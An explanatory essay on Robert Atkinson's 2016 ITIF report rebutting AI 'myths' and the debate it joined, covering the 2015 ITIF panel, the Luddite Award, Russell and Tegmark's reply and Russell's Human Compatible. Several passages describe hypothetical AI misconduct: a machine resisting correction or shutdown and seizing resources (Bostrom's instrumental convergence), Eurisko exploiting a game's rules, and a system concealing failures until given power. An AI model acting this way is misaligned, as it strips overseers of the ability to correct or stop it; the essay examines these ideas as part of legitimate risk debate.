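# Robert Atkinson's 2016 ITIF report on AI "myths" and the dispute over AI alarmism

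## The 2015 panel, the Luddite Award and the first reply

In June 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published "'It's Going to Kill Us!' and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a report by its president, Robert Atkinson. The report set out to rebut five common fears about AI, including existential risk, the fear that machines might one day wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Atkinson had debated the question with AI researchers on a public panel in June 2015, and in January 2016 ITIF had given a mock prize, the Luddite Award, to the people warning about AI's dangers. Two scientists who disagreed with him had already replied in print before the report came out.

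Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a nonprofit that works on technology, trade and productivity policy, and he has served on advisory commissions under five US presidents. ITIF lists among its first principles that innovation is "almost always a force for good", and it holds that public policy should nearly always err on the side of encouraging it. Corporations, foundations and individuals fund ITIF. The donors above $10,000 in its *Our Supporters* list now include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which have a financial stake in AI. They also include SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, whom ITIF singled out in the dispute over AI alarmism. The list is recent, so it does not establish who funded ITIF in 2015.

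The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* describes them as skilled users of the technology of their day who objected to the way industrialists were destroying their livelihoods. ITIF uses "neo-Luddite" much more loosely, for people it says obstruct technological progress.

### The warnings

The most careful version of the fear came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as a machine that far exceeds human ability in practically every field that matters. Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) laid out the two claims the argument rests on. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because intelligence only measures how well an agent achieves its goals. It is logically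 possible for a mind as able as Einstein's to have counting blades of grass as its final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps are useful for a wide range of final goals. These steps include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

Together these give a machine with a badly chosen goal a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct it or switch it off. Without any malice, it would do what its makers asked for, which may be far from what they wanted. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is told to keep people "safe and happy" and entombs everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

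Bostrom also argued that a system's intelligence could grow very fast once the system supplied most of the effort to improve it, and that a single project might then get far ahead of all the others. He treated the rate of growth as the total effort put into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. This argument was the most contested part of the book. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that the complexity that limits human minds might also limit machines. Brundage considered the question unsettled but thought Bostrom had shown that it deserved research. Bostrom was tentative about dates. He saw a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, by the middle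 of the century, and some chance of its coming much sooner or much later.

The public heard shorter versions of Bostrom's warning. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a post that appears in eTeknix's *Elon Musk Nominated for Luddite Award Over “Alarmist” Views on AI*. That October he told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", a line that spread widely through reports such as CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff*. The physicist Stephen Hawking said late in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates did not understand why some people were unconcerned, according to Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). These remarks included almost none of Bostrom's reasoning,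 so people who read only the "demon" quote could understandably think no reasoning lay behind it.

Researchers made more specific requests in two open letters of 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, issued the first on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). In this letter, FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the word "extinction", and its darkest phrase is "potential pitfalls". The signatories included heads of leading laboratories, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Four days after the letter, Musk announced $10 million for such research, which FLI would administer, according to the Campaign to Stop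 Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*.

The second letter, in late July, concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its signatories wanted a ban on such offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, announced it with Toby Walsh at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped to organise it. The signatories feared an arms race that would end with cheap killing machines in the hands of terrorists and dictators. They also feared that such weapons would taint their field and set off a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Atkinson had voiced the same fear of a backlash four weeks earlier, but he expected warnings about AI to cause it.

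### The panel of 30 June 2015

The panel took place at a 2015 ITIF event titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* Krakovna's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015) lists the five panellists: Atkinson; Russell; Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align superintelligent systems with human values; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon; and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, opened the discussion.

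Nobody on the panel wanted AI research to stop. Russell's worry was close to Bostrom's. CIO's *The Terminator question* reported him saying that if a system takes in more information than you, looks further ahead and has goals that are not exactly yours, "then you have a problem". He said it might also find ways to avoid being shut down. Soares complained that the world was spending thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable, and very little on getting them to conform to human goals. Veloso was the most doubtful about superintelligence. She said researchers could make computers very good at particular tasks such as chess, but she did not foresee the integration of abilities like language and planning. Arkin wanted basic research to press on, but he called AI researchers, himself included, "an arrogant crew" and told the audience not to leave the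 social questions to them.

InsideSources judged Atkinson the most strident of the five. He said that AI was going to alleviate poverty and cure diseases, and that the country should be doubling or tripling its research. Talking about AI in "apocalyptic terms", he argued, worked against that. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) records his view that work on safety precautions should happen now, but that harping on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress. He then rebuked the other panellists for earlier statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism.

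Soares answered that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would matter enormously. He had found the weak point in Atkinson's rebuke, which works only if the chance is negligible. If it is anything like five percent, "we could all die" is accurate, and a scientist who avoids suggesting it is withholding something the public ought to know. The press accounts of the event record no argument from Atkinson that the chance was negligible. He did agree, when Russell said that researchers should be ready to change direction if their work was leading somewhere bad, that a high enough risk should outweigh any benefit. The remaining disagreement was about the size of the risk and the effects of talking about it publicly.

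The day after the panel, FLI announced about $7 million in grants, from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, to 37 research teams. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, names Veloso and a MIRI researcher among the project leaders. Russell also held a grant and sat on FLI's board. Three of Atkinson's four fellow panellists had a link to the new safety money, but Veloso, one of the three, thought superintelligence the least likely, so the grants are a poor guide to the panellists' beliefs.

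### The Luddite Award

ITIF had created the award a year earlier. The first winners were the states that had blocked Musk's car company, Tesla, from selling vehicles within their borders (ITIF 2015), so ITIF had in effect taken Musk's side.

On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) published ten nominees for the year's "worst innovation killers". They included states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling. The two AI nominees were alarmists who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" and advocates of a ban on "killer robots". In its press release ITIF (2015) named Musk and Hawking among the alarmists, and Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky among the advocates of a ban. The public voted online for about a month, and on 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent. It did not give the number of votes,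 and an open web poll with ten options is weak evidence of what the public thought.

Some newspapers and websites treated the two nominations as one. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, wrote in the *Independent* that the prize was for warnings about both AI and killer robots, and that ITIF had not directly named the two men, although its press release did name them. Inverse's *The people calling Elon Musk a Luddite are trolling the future* traced the "alarmists" nomination to the July letter on weapons. The confusion did some damage, because the case for a weapons ban does not depend on superintelligence, and the letter's signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years.

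*Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, Price's story for the *Guardian*, quotes ITIF's case against the alarmists at length. ITIF argued that people are rightly amazed by the machines of 2015, such as IBM's question-answering system Watson or a thermostat that learns, but that anyone who expects such devices to take over the world misunderstands what AI is. It said that whether machines will ever become fully autonomous is open to debate, but that it "should not be debatable" that this future is "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)". ITIF concluded that it is too early to worry, and that raising "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" makes it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support AI research. In January Atkinson added that a country that wants more productivity, more jobs and higher wages should be accelerating AI.

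This argument starts by rebutting a claim that nobody of note had made, that Watson or a thermostat would take over the world. ITIF also misstates Bostrom's concern as a rebellion, in which AI advances until its goals no longer fit with ours and machines "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Bostrom describes a problem of specification, in which the goal can be wrong from the first day and human deaths can be a side effect. Months earlier, Brundage had complained about commentators who treated the limits of present systems as settling the matter, when Bostrom's point was that safety might take decades of work.

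ITIF gave no support for the figure of a century. It was odd for ITIF to treat the figure as beyond debate, since in its own summary of the June panel, the speakers' estimates for superhuman machines ranged from 5 to 150 years.

Gizmodo quotes Atkinson as writing that a continued campaign against AI could dry up funding for research, "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He was therefore worried about which research got funded as well as the total amount. This is in tension with the support for safety work he had expressed in June.

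He argued that replacing soldiers with robots would make an army more capable and its personnel safer. Designers might also program the robots to engage only known enemy combatants, which could reduce civilian deaths.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied on 24 December, three days into the voting, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They addressed the luddite label, the weapons and the value of long-term safety research. Tegmark was president of FLI, which published the piece, and Russell was on its board. FLI was distributing Musk's $10 million, and the two men had helped to write or launch the letters under attack. These ties explain their heated tone (they called ITIF's report "surprisingly polemic"), but they have no bearing on whether the arguments are sound, and the same is true of ITIF's donors and its arguments.

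Russell and Tegmark were scathing about the label. They noted that Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, and Norbert Wiener, who did the same for control theory, had both foreseen trouble from superhuman machines. If Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk are all Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said their movement aimed to keep AI research going by making sure it stayed beneficial, and that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda in the two letters. The signatures show wide support for safety research, which Atkinson said he supported too. But a researcher could sign the January letter, with its talk of pitfalls, and still think Musk's demon absurd.

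ITIF kept the award but backed away from the word "Luddite". Musk "is the antithesis of a Luddite", Atkinson told CNET in a remark that ITIF reproduced, but he was "giving aid and comfort to the Luddite community". Atkinson said it was not inappropriate to raise the issue of safe development, but added, "The problem is their tone scares people." In the January announcement, ITIF likewise called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology, and credited Musk with investing as much as almost anyone in AI research, including research on its safety. The concession was substantive because ITIF's own definition, as quoted by Price, was that a Luddite "seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", and Atkinson now agreed that the winners were not trying to do that.

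It also refutes the reply's harshest charge, that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to humanity for fear of losing funding. He had asked for a calmer tone, and "summoning the demon" is hard to defend as a contribution to policy. But he never showed how a scientist who believes extinction is possible could say so without scaring people.

Other writers also criticized the label. In *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*, Maynard (2015) pointed to asbestos and PCBs, where people had ignored early warnings and suffered for it, and argued that asking what could go wrong is part of innovating responsibly. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objected that name-calling shuts down debate, whereas an honest critic of exaggerated worries points out the errors in them. It also asked whether supporters of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting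 chemicals, were Luddites too.

On weapons, the two sides mostly did not address each other's arguments. Russell and Tegmark compared the AI researchers to the biologists and chemists who had backed bans on biological and chemical weapons. Those bans had left both sciences flourishing and had not harmed US security, as President Nixon had stressed when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. This is a fair answer to the worry that a ban would hurt the AI field, but it does not address Atkinson's claim that robots could spare soldiers and civilians. The July letter had partly answered that claim by arguing that wars are easier to start when one's own side suffers fewer casualties, but Russell and Tegmark did not repeat the argument.

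They answered the funding argument by writing that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate had intensified. Their example was the $1 billion behind OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory with Musk as co-chair. Earlier in the reply, they mentioned two smaller sums, $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme Trust, as support for the goal of keeping AI beneficial. The Leverhulme money was for a Cambridge centre on the long-term opportunities and challenges of AI, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford and Russell at Berkeley, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*. Both sums would have been poor evidence about AI funding in general, because they went largely to the kind of work that Atkinson had exempted from his prediction. OpenAI was a better example because it was going to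 build AI. But the $1 billion was a pledge, and its founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to the announcement in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015).

Investment might have risen even faster without the scare stories, as a defender of Atkinson could argue, but he had produced no evidence of this, and a prediction of a funding shortage looks poor when investment is rising fast. Russell and Tegmark suggested that AI might instead be slowed by a visible failure of control, something like the stock market's "Flash Crash", that shook public confidence in the technology.

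Russell and Tegmark's best argument was about time, and ITIF's January announcement did not address it. AI researchers who were surveyed gave arrival dates from "not very far off" to never, so the century was open to debate. But Russell and Tegmark wrote that the hardest questions in the control problem, the problem of keeping machines more capable than people under human control, "may take decades to answer", and the answers have to be ready before the machines are. Even if Atkinson was right that the machines were a long way off, the work would be premature only if it could also be done quickly. Neither side had estimated how long it would take, but the possibility that it would take decades was enough reason to start early, and Atkinson needed to rule that out to justify waiting.

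## What the June 2016 report argued

ITIF published Atkinson's report on 6 June 2016, less than five months after announcing the Luddite Award. Atkinson (2016) wrote *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future* for policymakers, who were then forming their views on AI. The White House had chartered a subcommittee on AI in May, according to an October report by its National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). In early July Atkinson posted a shorter version, *5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, on HuffPost's platform for outside contributors. It appeared the same week as a White House discussion of AI's social and economic implications, and ITIF pointed out the timing when it promoted the piece.

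Atkinson thanked six people for their input, including two ITIF colleagues. The best known were Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and Roger Schank, an AI researcher who had moved into education. Atkinson did not list any of the four researchers from the 2015 panel.

Four of the five myths concern harms less severe than extinction. Atkinson predicted that AI would raise productivity modestly and leave total employment unchanged. He argued that virtually all AI was narrow, built for one kind of task, so it would replace few whole occupations. Where it did save labour, he expected lower prices or higher wages to give people money to spend on things that other workers make. He accepted that some skills would fade, as horse-riding did after the car, but thought the proper test was whether machines make fewer errors than people overall. He was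 sure they would, since otherwise nobody would use them. On privacy, he argued that organisations already analysed large amounts of data without AI and that the same laws would apply with it. He blamed bias on the instructions people give a system or the data it learns from, and he expected most systems to be less biased than human decision-makers.

### The fifth myth

The remaining myth is that smart machines will take over and perhaps exterminate the human race. Atkinson replied that we will be lucky if they ever become "smart enough to make us a sandwich". He argued that AI is progressing slowly, that a machine is unlikely ever to match the human mind, and that if one did, people would keep it under control.

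Either of the last two premises would be enough by itself if it were certain. Nobody would need to control human-level AI if it were impossible to build, and its arrival date would not matter if control were guaranteed. But Atkinson called human-level AI "unlikely", not impossible, so if it does arrive, his argument depends entirely on the premise about control.

His evidence for slow progress was that the processing power of silicon chips was "slowing down" and that progress outside deep learning was "relatively modest". (Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data.) If both claims are true, they show that human-level AI will come later than enthusiasts expect, but they give no reason to think it will never come or will be safer when it does.

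The exception for deep learning also leaves out most of the recent change in the field. Khatchadourian (2015) gave examples in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. In a common test of image recognition, people misidentified about 5 percent of photographs and Google's network misidentified 4.8 percent. The MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio had said that it would take at least twenty more years of research before computers could describe an image, and a month later Google announced a network that wrote captions.

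Atkinson assumed that AI advances roughly as fast as chips do. But his adviser Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, had credited deep learning's success to new data sets and new scientific ideas as well as to massive computing power in server farms. Slower progress in chips would hold back only the computing power, and a company can make up for some of that by buying more chips.

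Atkinson argued that minds and machines are "completely different systems", so even major advances in computing are highly unlikely to give a machine humanity's intellectual capacity, imagination or adaptability. He did not explain why the difference would prevent this. A machine can work differently from a person and still outperform one, as chess programs do when they beat every grandmaster by searching through far more moves than a person could. The difference might even increase the risk. People usually understand the unstated parts of a request because they share a social world with the person making it. According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom argued that a machine could be highly intelligent without any such social awareness.

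Atkinson had better support in a line he quoted from Brooks, that "we generalize from performance to competence" and so grossly overestimate machines. We can safely assume that a person who labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" also knows where the baby is in the picture and how to pick it up, but a program that produces the same label may have neither ability. Brooks thought that the networks of the day could mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby. He made the same point about chess programs, which cannot explain a move to a pupil or even represent the fact that they are playing a game.

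This is a good argument against anyone who saw IBM's Watson win a quiz show and concluded that human-level AI was close. It is much weaker against Bostrom, who was asking what a machine with general competence would do if somebody built one. The line Atkinson quoted also covers only today's machines and those of "the next few decades", so it does not support a claim about what computing will ever produce. Brooks did conclude that fears of runaway AI "are not even remotely well grounded", but he also wrote that "we really have no idea how hard it will be" to give deep learning the abilities it lacked. He recalled that many researchers had once been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the algorithm behind deep learning, had no future. Those remarks support uncertainty about human-level AI far better than they support calling it "highly unlikely".

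The sandwich joke is Brooks's mistake in reverse. It is a generalization from one task that machines do badly to overall incompetence, but a program that cannot butter bread may still be very good at something dangerous.

The report's argument depends most on its premise about control, which has the least support. Atkinson wrote that human-level machines will stay under human control because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe", with benefits that outweigh the costs, "just as we do with all technologies in the marketplace". This would settle the question if it were true, but it requires three other things to be true as well.

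Developers would have to be able to tell beforehand whether a system is safe. A manufacturer can test toasters until they fail without doing much harm. But a machine more capable than its testers might show its most important failure only after people have given it real power, when the harm would no longer be confined to a test. Atkinson noted, in his pages on bias, that machine-learning systems "continuously adjust and improve based on experience", so the system in use a year later may differ from the one that passed inspection.

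Developers would also have to bear the consequences of their mistakes. A carmaker that sells a dangerous car faces recalls, lawsuits and lost customers, which is a large part of why cars are fairly safe. But a company can't lose more than it owns, and after an extinction no court would be left to hold it liable, so a gamble that risks everybody's future can look profitable to the firm that takes it.

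"We" would have to mean everyone, because one careless developer could be enough. In the 1990s Bostrom had predicted the opposite. He wrote that if there were no way to guarantee that superior artificial intellects would never harm people, "then they will probably be created nevertheless", since neither commerce nor governments could resist them. Atkinson had probably seen this passage, because it appears in Khatchadourian's profile, and the Huffington Post version used the profile's phrase "a philosopher of remarkable influence" to describe Bostrom.

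The profile also describes a conversation between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in deep learning who was then at Google. Hinton expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". One conversation proves little about developers in general, and DeepMind's decision to make an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google supports Atkinson's side. But "never" is a very strong claim, and Atkinson supported it only by pointing to the marketplace, where companies sold asbestos for decades. Markets often make products safe by correcting harm after it happens, which is sensible when correction is possible.

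### Shovels and tractors

Atkinson opened the discussion by writing that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors", because they are tools in the service of humans. The comparison fairly described the speech recognition on a 2016 smartphone, but it fits less well when a user gives a system a goal and leaves it to work out how to achieve it.

Khatchadourian describes an early case, a 1981 program called Eurisko that taught itself a naval war game. After ten thousand practice matches, it settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable, and won a national tournament. The other players insisted on new rules, but Eurisko won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was a tool that did what its maker asked, but unlike a shovel, it found its own means of doing so, which his opponents considered outrageous. Bostrom had considered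 whether building a machine that only answers questions would avoid the problem, but he was unsure because "there might be agent-like processes within it".

In his section on bias, Atkinson wrote that when an algorithm produces an unintended and discriminatory result, the technology is not malicious, and often "it simply follows instructions". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes more or less the same argument about far more capable systems, but Atkinson did not notice the similarity. In his section on extinction, he returned to ITIF's picture of a rebellion, in which machines "decide they are better off without humans".

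Atkinson (2018) later published a 50-page version in *The IUP Journal of Computer Sciences*. Its abstract still calls AI systems "tools in the service of humans" but omits the comparison to shovels and tractors. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the accompanying description, which presents computing as moving towards something that "effectively reasons, thinks and learns".

### Bostrom's Disneyland

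Atkinson also misread Bostrom in the Huffington Post version. He took Bostrom's phrases "economic miracles and technological awesomeness" and "a Disneyland without children" to describe a world where nobody is left to enjoy the miracles because, as Atkinson put it, the AI "would first kill us all".

Atkinson added the killing. *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), a blog post from the summer the book came out, quotes the passage from page 173 along with the sentences before it. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine, "as an extreme case", a rich and busy society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on the planet today, in which no being is conscious or has a welfare that matters morally. The society is uninhabited in the sense that its machines experience nothing.

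Bostrom is discussing a future in which many artificial minds compete for work and no single one dominates. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to these pages, this competition may eventually produce minds that are not conscious, if consciousness is not the most effective way for them to earn wages. Atkinson changed Bostrom's claim that we "could" imagine this outcome into a claim that it "would" happen.

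Atkinson's misreading is less unfair than it looks, because the machines in this scenario do replace people and Bostrom argues elsewhere in the book that AI could wipe out humanity. Atkinson attributed to Bostrom a view he holds, but the quotation comes from a discussion of a different view. The real scenario is harder for Atkinson to answer than the one he invented. No machine rebels in it and every participant does what the market rewards, so an appeal to "all technologies in the marketplace" does not answer it.

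### The innovation principle

Atkinson advised governments to follow what ITIF calls the innovation principle. They should assume that AI will be fundamentally good and deal with its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which a possible serious harm justifies restrictions even without proof. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) later explained that ITIF favors the innovation principle because the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk.

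Regulators who follow the precautionary principle will sometimes hold back a safe technology, depriving people of its benefits, while those who follow the innovation principle will sometimes allow a dangerous one. Which mistake is worse depends heavily on whether anyone can repair the damage.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new technology has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would do $100 billion of damage a year. A year of testing would find the flaw, but the delay would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits.

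- If engineers can repair the flaw within a year of its appearance, going ahead without the test has an expected cost of 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The test costs ten times what it saves, and Atkinson is right.
- If nobody can ever repair it and the damage continues for a century, the total is $10 trillion and the expected cost is $100 billion. Now the test saves ten times what it costs.

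The flaw, its probability and the yearly damage are the same in both cases. The test is worth its price only if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent when repair is possible, but a chance of 0.1 percent is enough when it is not. The good record of most innovations is therefore a good reason to skip the test only when repair is possible. Past experience is also a weak guide to extinction because, as Bostrom points out, nobody can go through it and learn from it.

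The illustration favours precaution by assuming that the test works. If testing caught only one flaw in ten, it would save $10 billion in the irreparable case and only break even. Atkinson could have used this point in his argument. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had once looked into the philosophical questions that advanced AI raises and concluded, Khatchadourian writes, that the problem was too remote to think about productively. If that was true in 2016, waiting would have added little safety. But Atkinson did not argue that safety research was premature, and doing so would have been hard to reconcile with his call for governments to fund it.

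Another objection, which Howard raises in *Apocalyptomania*, is that if we count extinction as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit, and no technology that carries such a chance could ever go ahead. Bostrom has reasoned in a similar way. In one of his calculations, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth vastly more than a billion lives. Reasoning of this kind can justify almost anything, and policymakers are right to distrust it. But the illustration above doesn't depend on it, because it uses a large but finite loss and a probability of 1 percent. It would favor Atkinson's position if the probability were one in a million. To defend the innovation principle for human-level AI, Atkinson needed to show either that the chance of losing control was tiny or that people could recover from it. His premise about control was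 meant to show that the chance was tiny.

### What Atkinson asked of governments

The June summary is mainly about regulation. Atkinson feared that policymakers would "seek to retard" AI's progress, and ITIF's press release, *New Report Rebuts Hyperbolic Myths About Hypothetical Harms from Artificial Intelligence* (2016), repeats this fear in its summary line. People who remember the report as a complaint about lost research money are probably thinking of the texts around the panel and the award. In January, for instance, ITIF (2016) had warned that panic could discourage "more robust public and private investment".

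Atkinson's shift from funding to government restrictions made his argument harder to refute. Russell and Tegmark had answered the claim about funding by pointing to record investment, but a government can restrict an industry even when investment is high. Evidence for the new claim had to come from governments, and in 2016 there was little of it. The NSTC's October report came with a strategic plan for federally funded AI research, which suggests that the government did not intend to slow AI down.

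The pressure for restrictions that did exist seems to have had little to do with fears of extinction. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University found that worries about discrimination and social inequality had prompted the most restrictive proposals in the public comments on AI that the White House had invited. Those worries belong to Atkinson's fourth myth. The commenters would presumably have asked for the same rules if Musk and Bostrom had kept silent.

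Atkinson also wanted governments to spend significantly more on AI research, including research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". The signatories of the January 2015 open letter had requested something similar. His proposal is even close to Musk's position as Atkinson summarised it, that AI threatens our existence, especially if nobody designs systems that can remain under human control.

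The request fits poorly with Atkinson's premise about control. If developers would build only machines that were largely safe, it is unclear why the public should pay to make them safer. He could have replied that the research gives developers the means to keep their machines safe, but then control would depend on research that had not yet succeeded, so he could not promise control. The Huffington Post version ended with the fifth myth and left out his recommendations, so its readers could not see the tension.

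## Russell's answer in Human Compatible and other replies

Russell returned to the dispute in October 2019 with *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book on the control problem. Chapter 6 sorts the reasons people give for not worrying about superintelligence into three groups. Some people deny that the problem exists, for example because they think superhuman AI is impossible or too far away. Others accept the risk but deflect it, saying that nobody can control research, that something else matters more, or that it is best to keep quiet. The rest offer an easy fix, such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. Russell allowed that a reasonable objection might exist, but wrote that he had "yet to see" one.

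Russell mentions ITIF twice in the chapter, under denial for the Luddite Award and under deflection for what Atkinson said on the 2015 panel. He does not cite the June 2016 report in any of the chapter's 34 notes, so the chapter is not a review of it. But he attacks all three of the report's premises as other people had stated them: that AI is progressing slowly, that it will probably never match the human mind, and that people would keep control if it did.

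### The award and the charge of silence

On pages 153–154 Russell calls the award's use of "Luddite" an "odd definition", since it would include Turing, Wiener, Musk, Gates and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He and Tegmark had made nearly the same point in 2015. In the book he adds that nobody would accuse nuclear engineers of Luddism for pointing out that a fission reaction needs control. He attributes the award to "tribalism in defense of technological progress".

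Russell's comparison with nuclear engineers is fair about motives, because an engineer who worries about controlling a reactor wants it to work, and most of the people ITIF mocked wanted AI to work. The comparison is less useful for judging whether the danger is real. Physicists knew what an uncontrolled chain reaction does, and Russell concedes five pages later that AI researchers are in a worse position than the physicists were, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown the public the consequences. He also leaves out that Atkinson had called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" soon after the award.

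Russell mentions Atkinson on page 158, under the heading "Silence", which he considers the most extreme form of deflection. He pairs Atkinson with AI100, a long-term Stanford project whose 2016 report had warned against approaching AI "primarily with fear and suspicion". Russell paraphrases the overall message as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding." In his endnote, he cites the video of ITIF's panel at 41 minutes and 30 seconds but does not mention that he was on the panel himself.

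The heading "Silence" is about half right for Atkinson. He backed safety work on the panel, as ITIF's summary records, and again in his report, which suggests he did not want people to stop mentioning risks altogether. But he did object to scientists telling policymakers and reporters that "we could all die", and a scientist who heeded him could have said little about extinction. The heading fits AI100 even less well, because AI100 objected to fear partly on the grounds that it could impede work on safety.

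Russell answers that if nobody knew about the risks, nobody would fund research to reduce them. This answer is strongest for the control problem. A government will pay for better software security without being warned about extinction, because hackers already exist, but it has no reason to pay for the control of superhuman machines until somebody explains how control might fail. Russell grants, in half a sentence, that there are "valid questions" about how to describe risks to the media, although most of Atkinson's complaint was about this.

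### Too far away, or impossible

Russell writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long the defence will take. The example illustrates his and Tegmark's 2015 argument that the time to start depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

Unlike the asteroid in this example, superintelligence is not certain to arrive. Russell gives a closer parallel in the same passage. NASA works on planetary defence to prepare for a danger that it has not found and that may not exist. No known asteroid poses a significant risk over the next hundred years, but about 74 percent of near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet are still undiscovered.

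A harder objection is that early work on AI safety may be useless. Engineers know how asteroids move, but in 2019 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would be built. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of such objections, Yampolskiy (2021) replies that researchers have already published a good deal on the subject. Publication doesn't show that the work is useful, though, because the results might not carry over to machines that nobody has yet designed. *Human Compatible* (2020), a review on the investor blog Bayesian Investor, takes a sensible middle position. The reviewer expects the people who build the first human-level AI to know better which safety methods are feasible, but still wants researchers to produce more proposals in the meantime.

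Russell answers those who think superhuman AI is impossible with an example from physics. In the early 1930s, leading physicists, especially Lord Rutherford, were confident that nobody could extract energy from atoms, but Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction in 1933. This example doesn't show that experts are generally wrong, and many predicted inventions never arrived. But Atkinson used the improbability of human-level AI as a reason to dismiss the risk, which required more confidence in his prediction than Rutherford's had deserved.

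Atkinson's reason for doubt was that minds and machines are completely different systems. Russell's best answer comes in his reply to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but survive only because people allow it. A machine could likewise lack some human abilities but have enough others to take charge. Bayesian Investor sees a contradiction here, because Russell had earlier called talk of a rising "machine IQ" nonsense. The two claims are compatible, because scoring chimpanzees and people on one scale can be pointless even when it is obvious which species controls the other's future.

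### Whether people would keep control

The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended a view close to Atkinson's claim that people would never build such machines unless they were largely safe. He expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to eliminate the serious risks, so he thinks drawing attention to them is counterproductive. Russell answers that a safety culture consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them. He compares relying on that culture while discouraging warnings to telling witnesses to a hit-and-run not to call an ambulance because somebody will call one.

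This argument works against Atkinson too, since markets also depend on people who notice defects and complain. But engineers mostly report defects in design reviews and technical papers. Atkinson could welcome those reports and still object to public talk of summoning demons.

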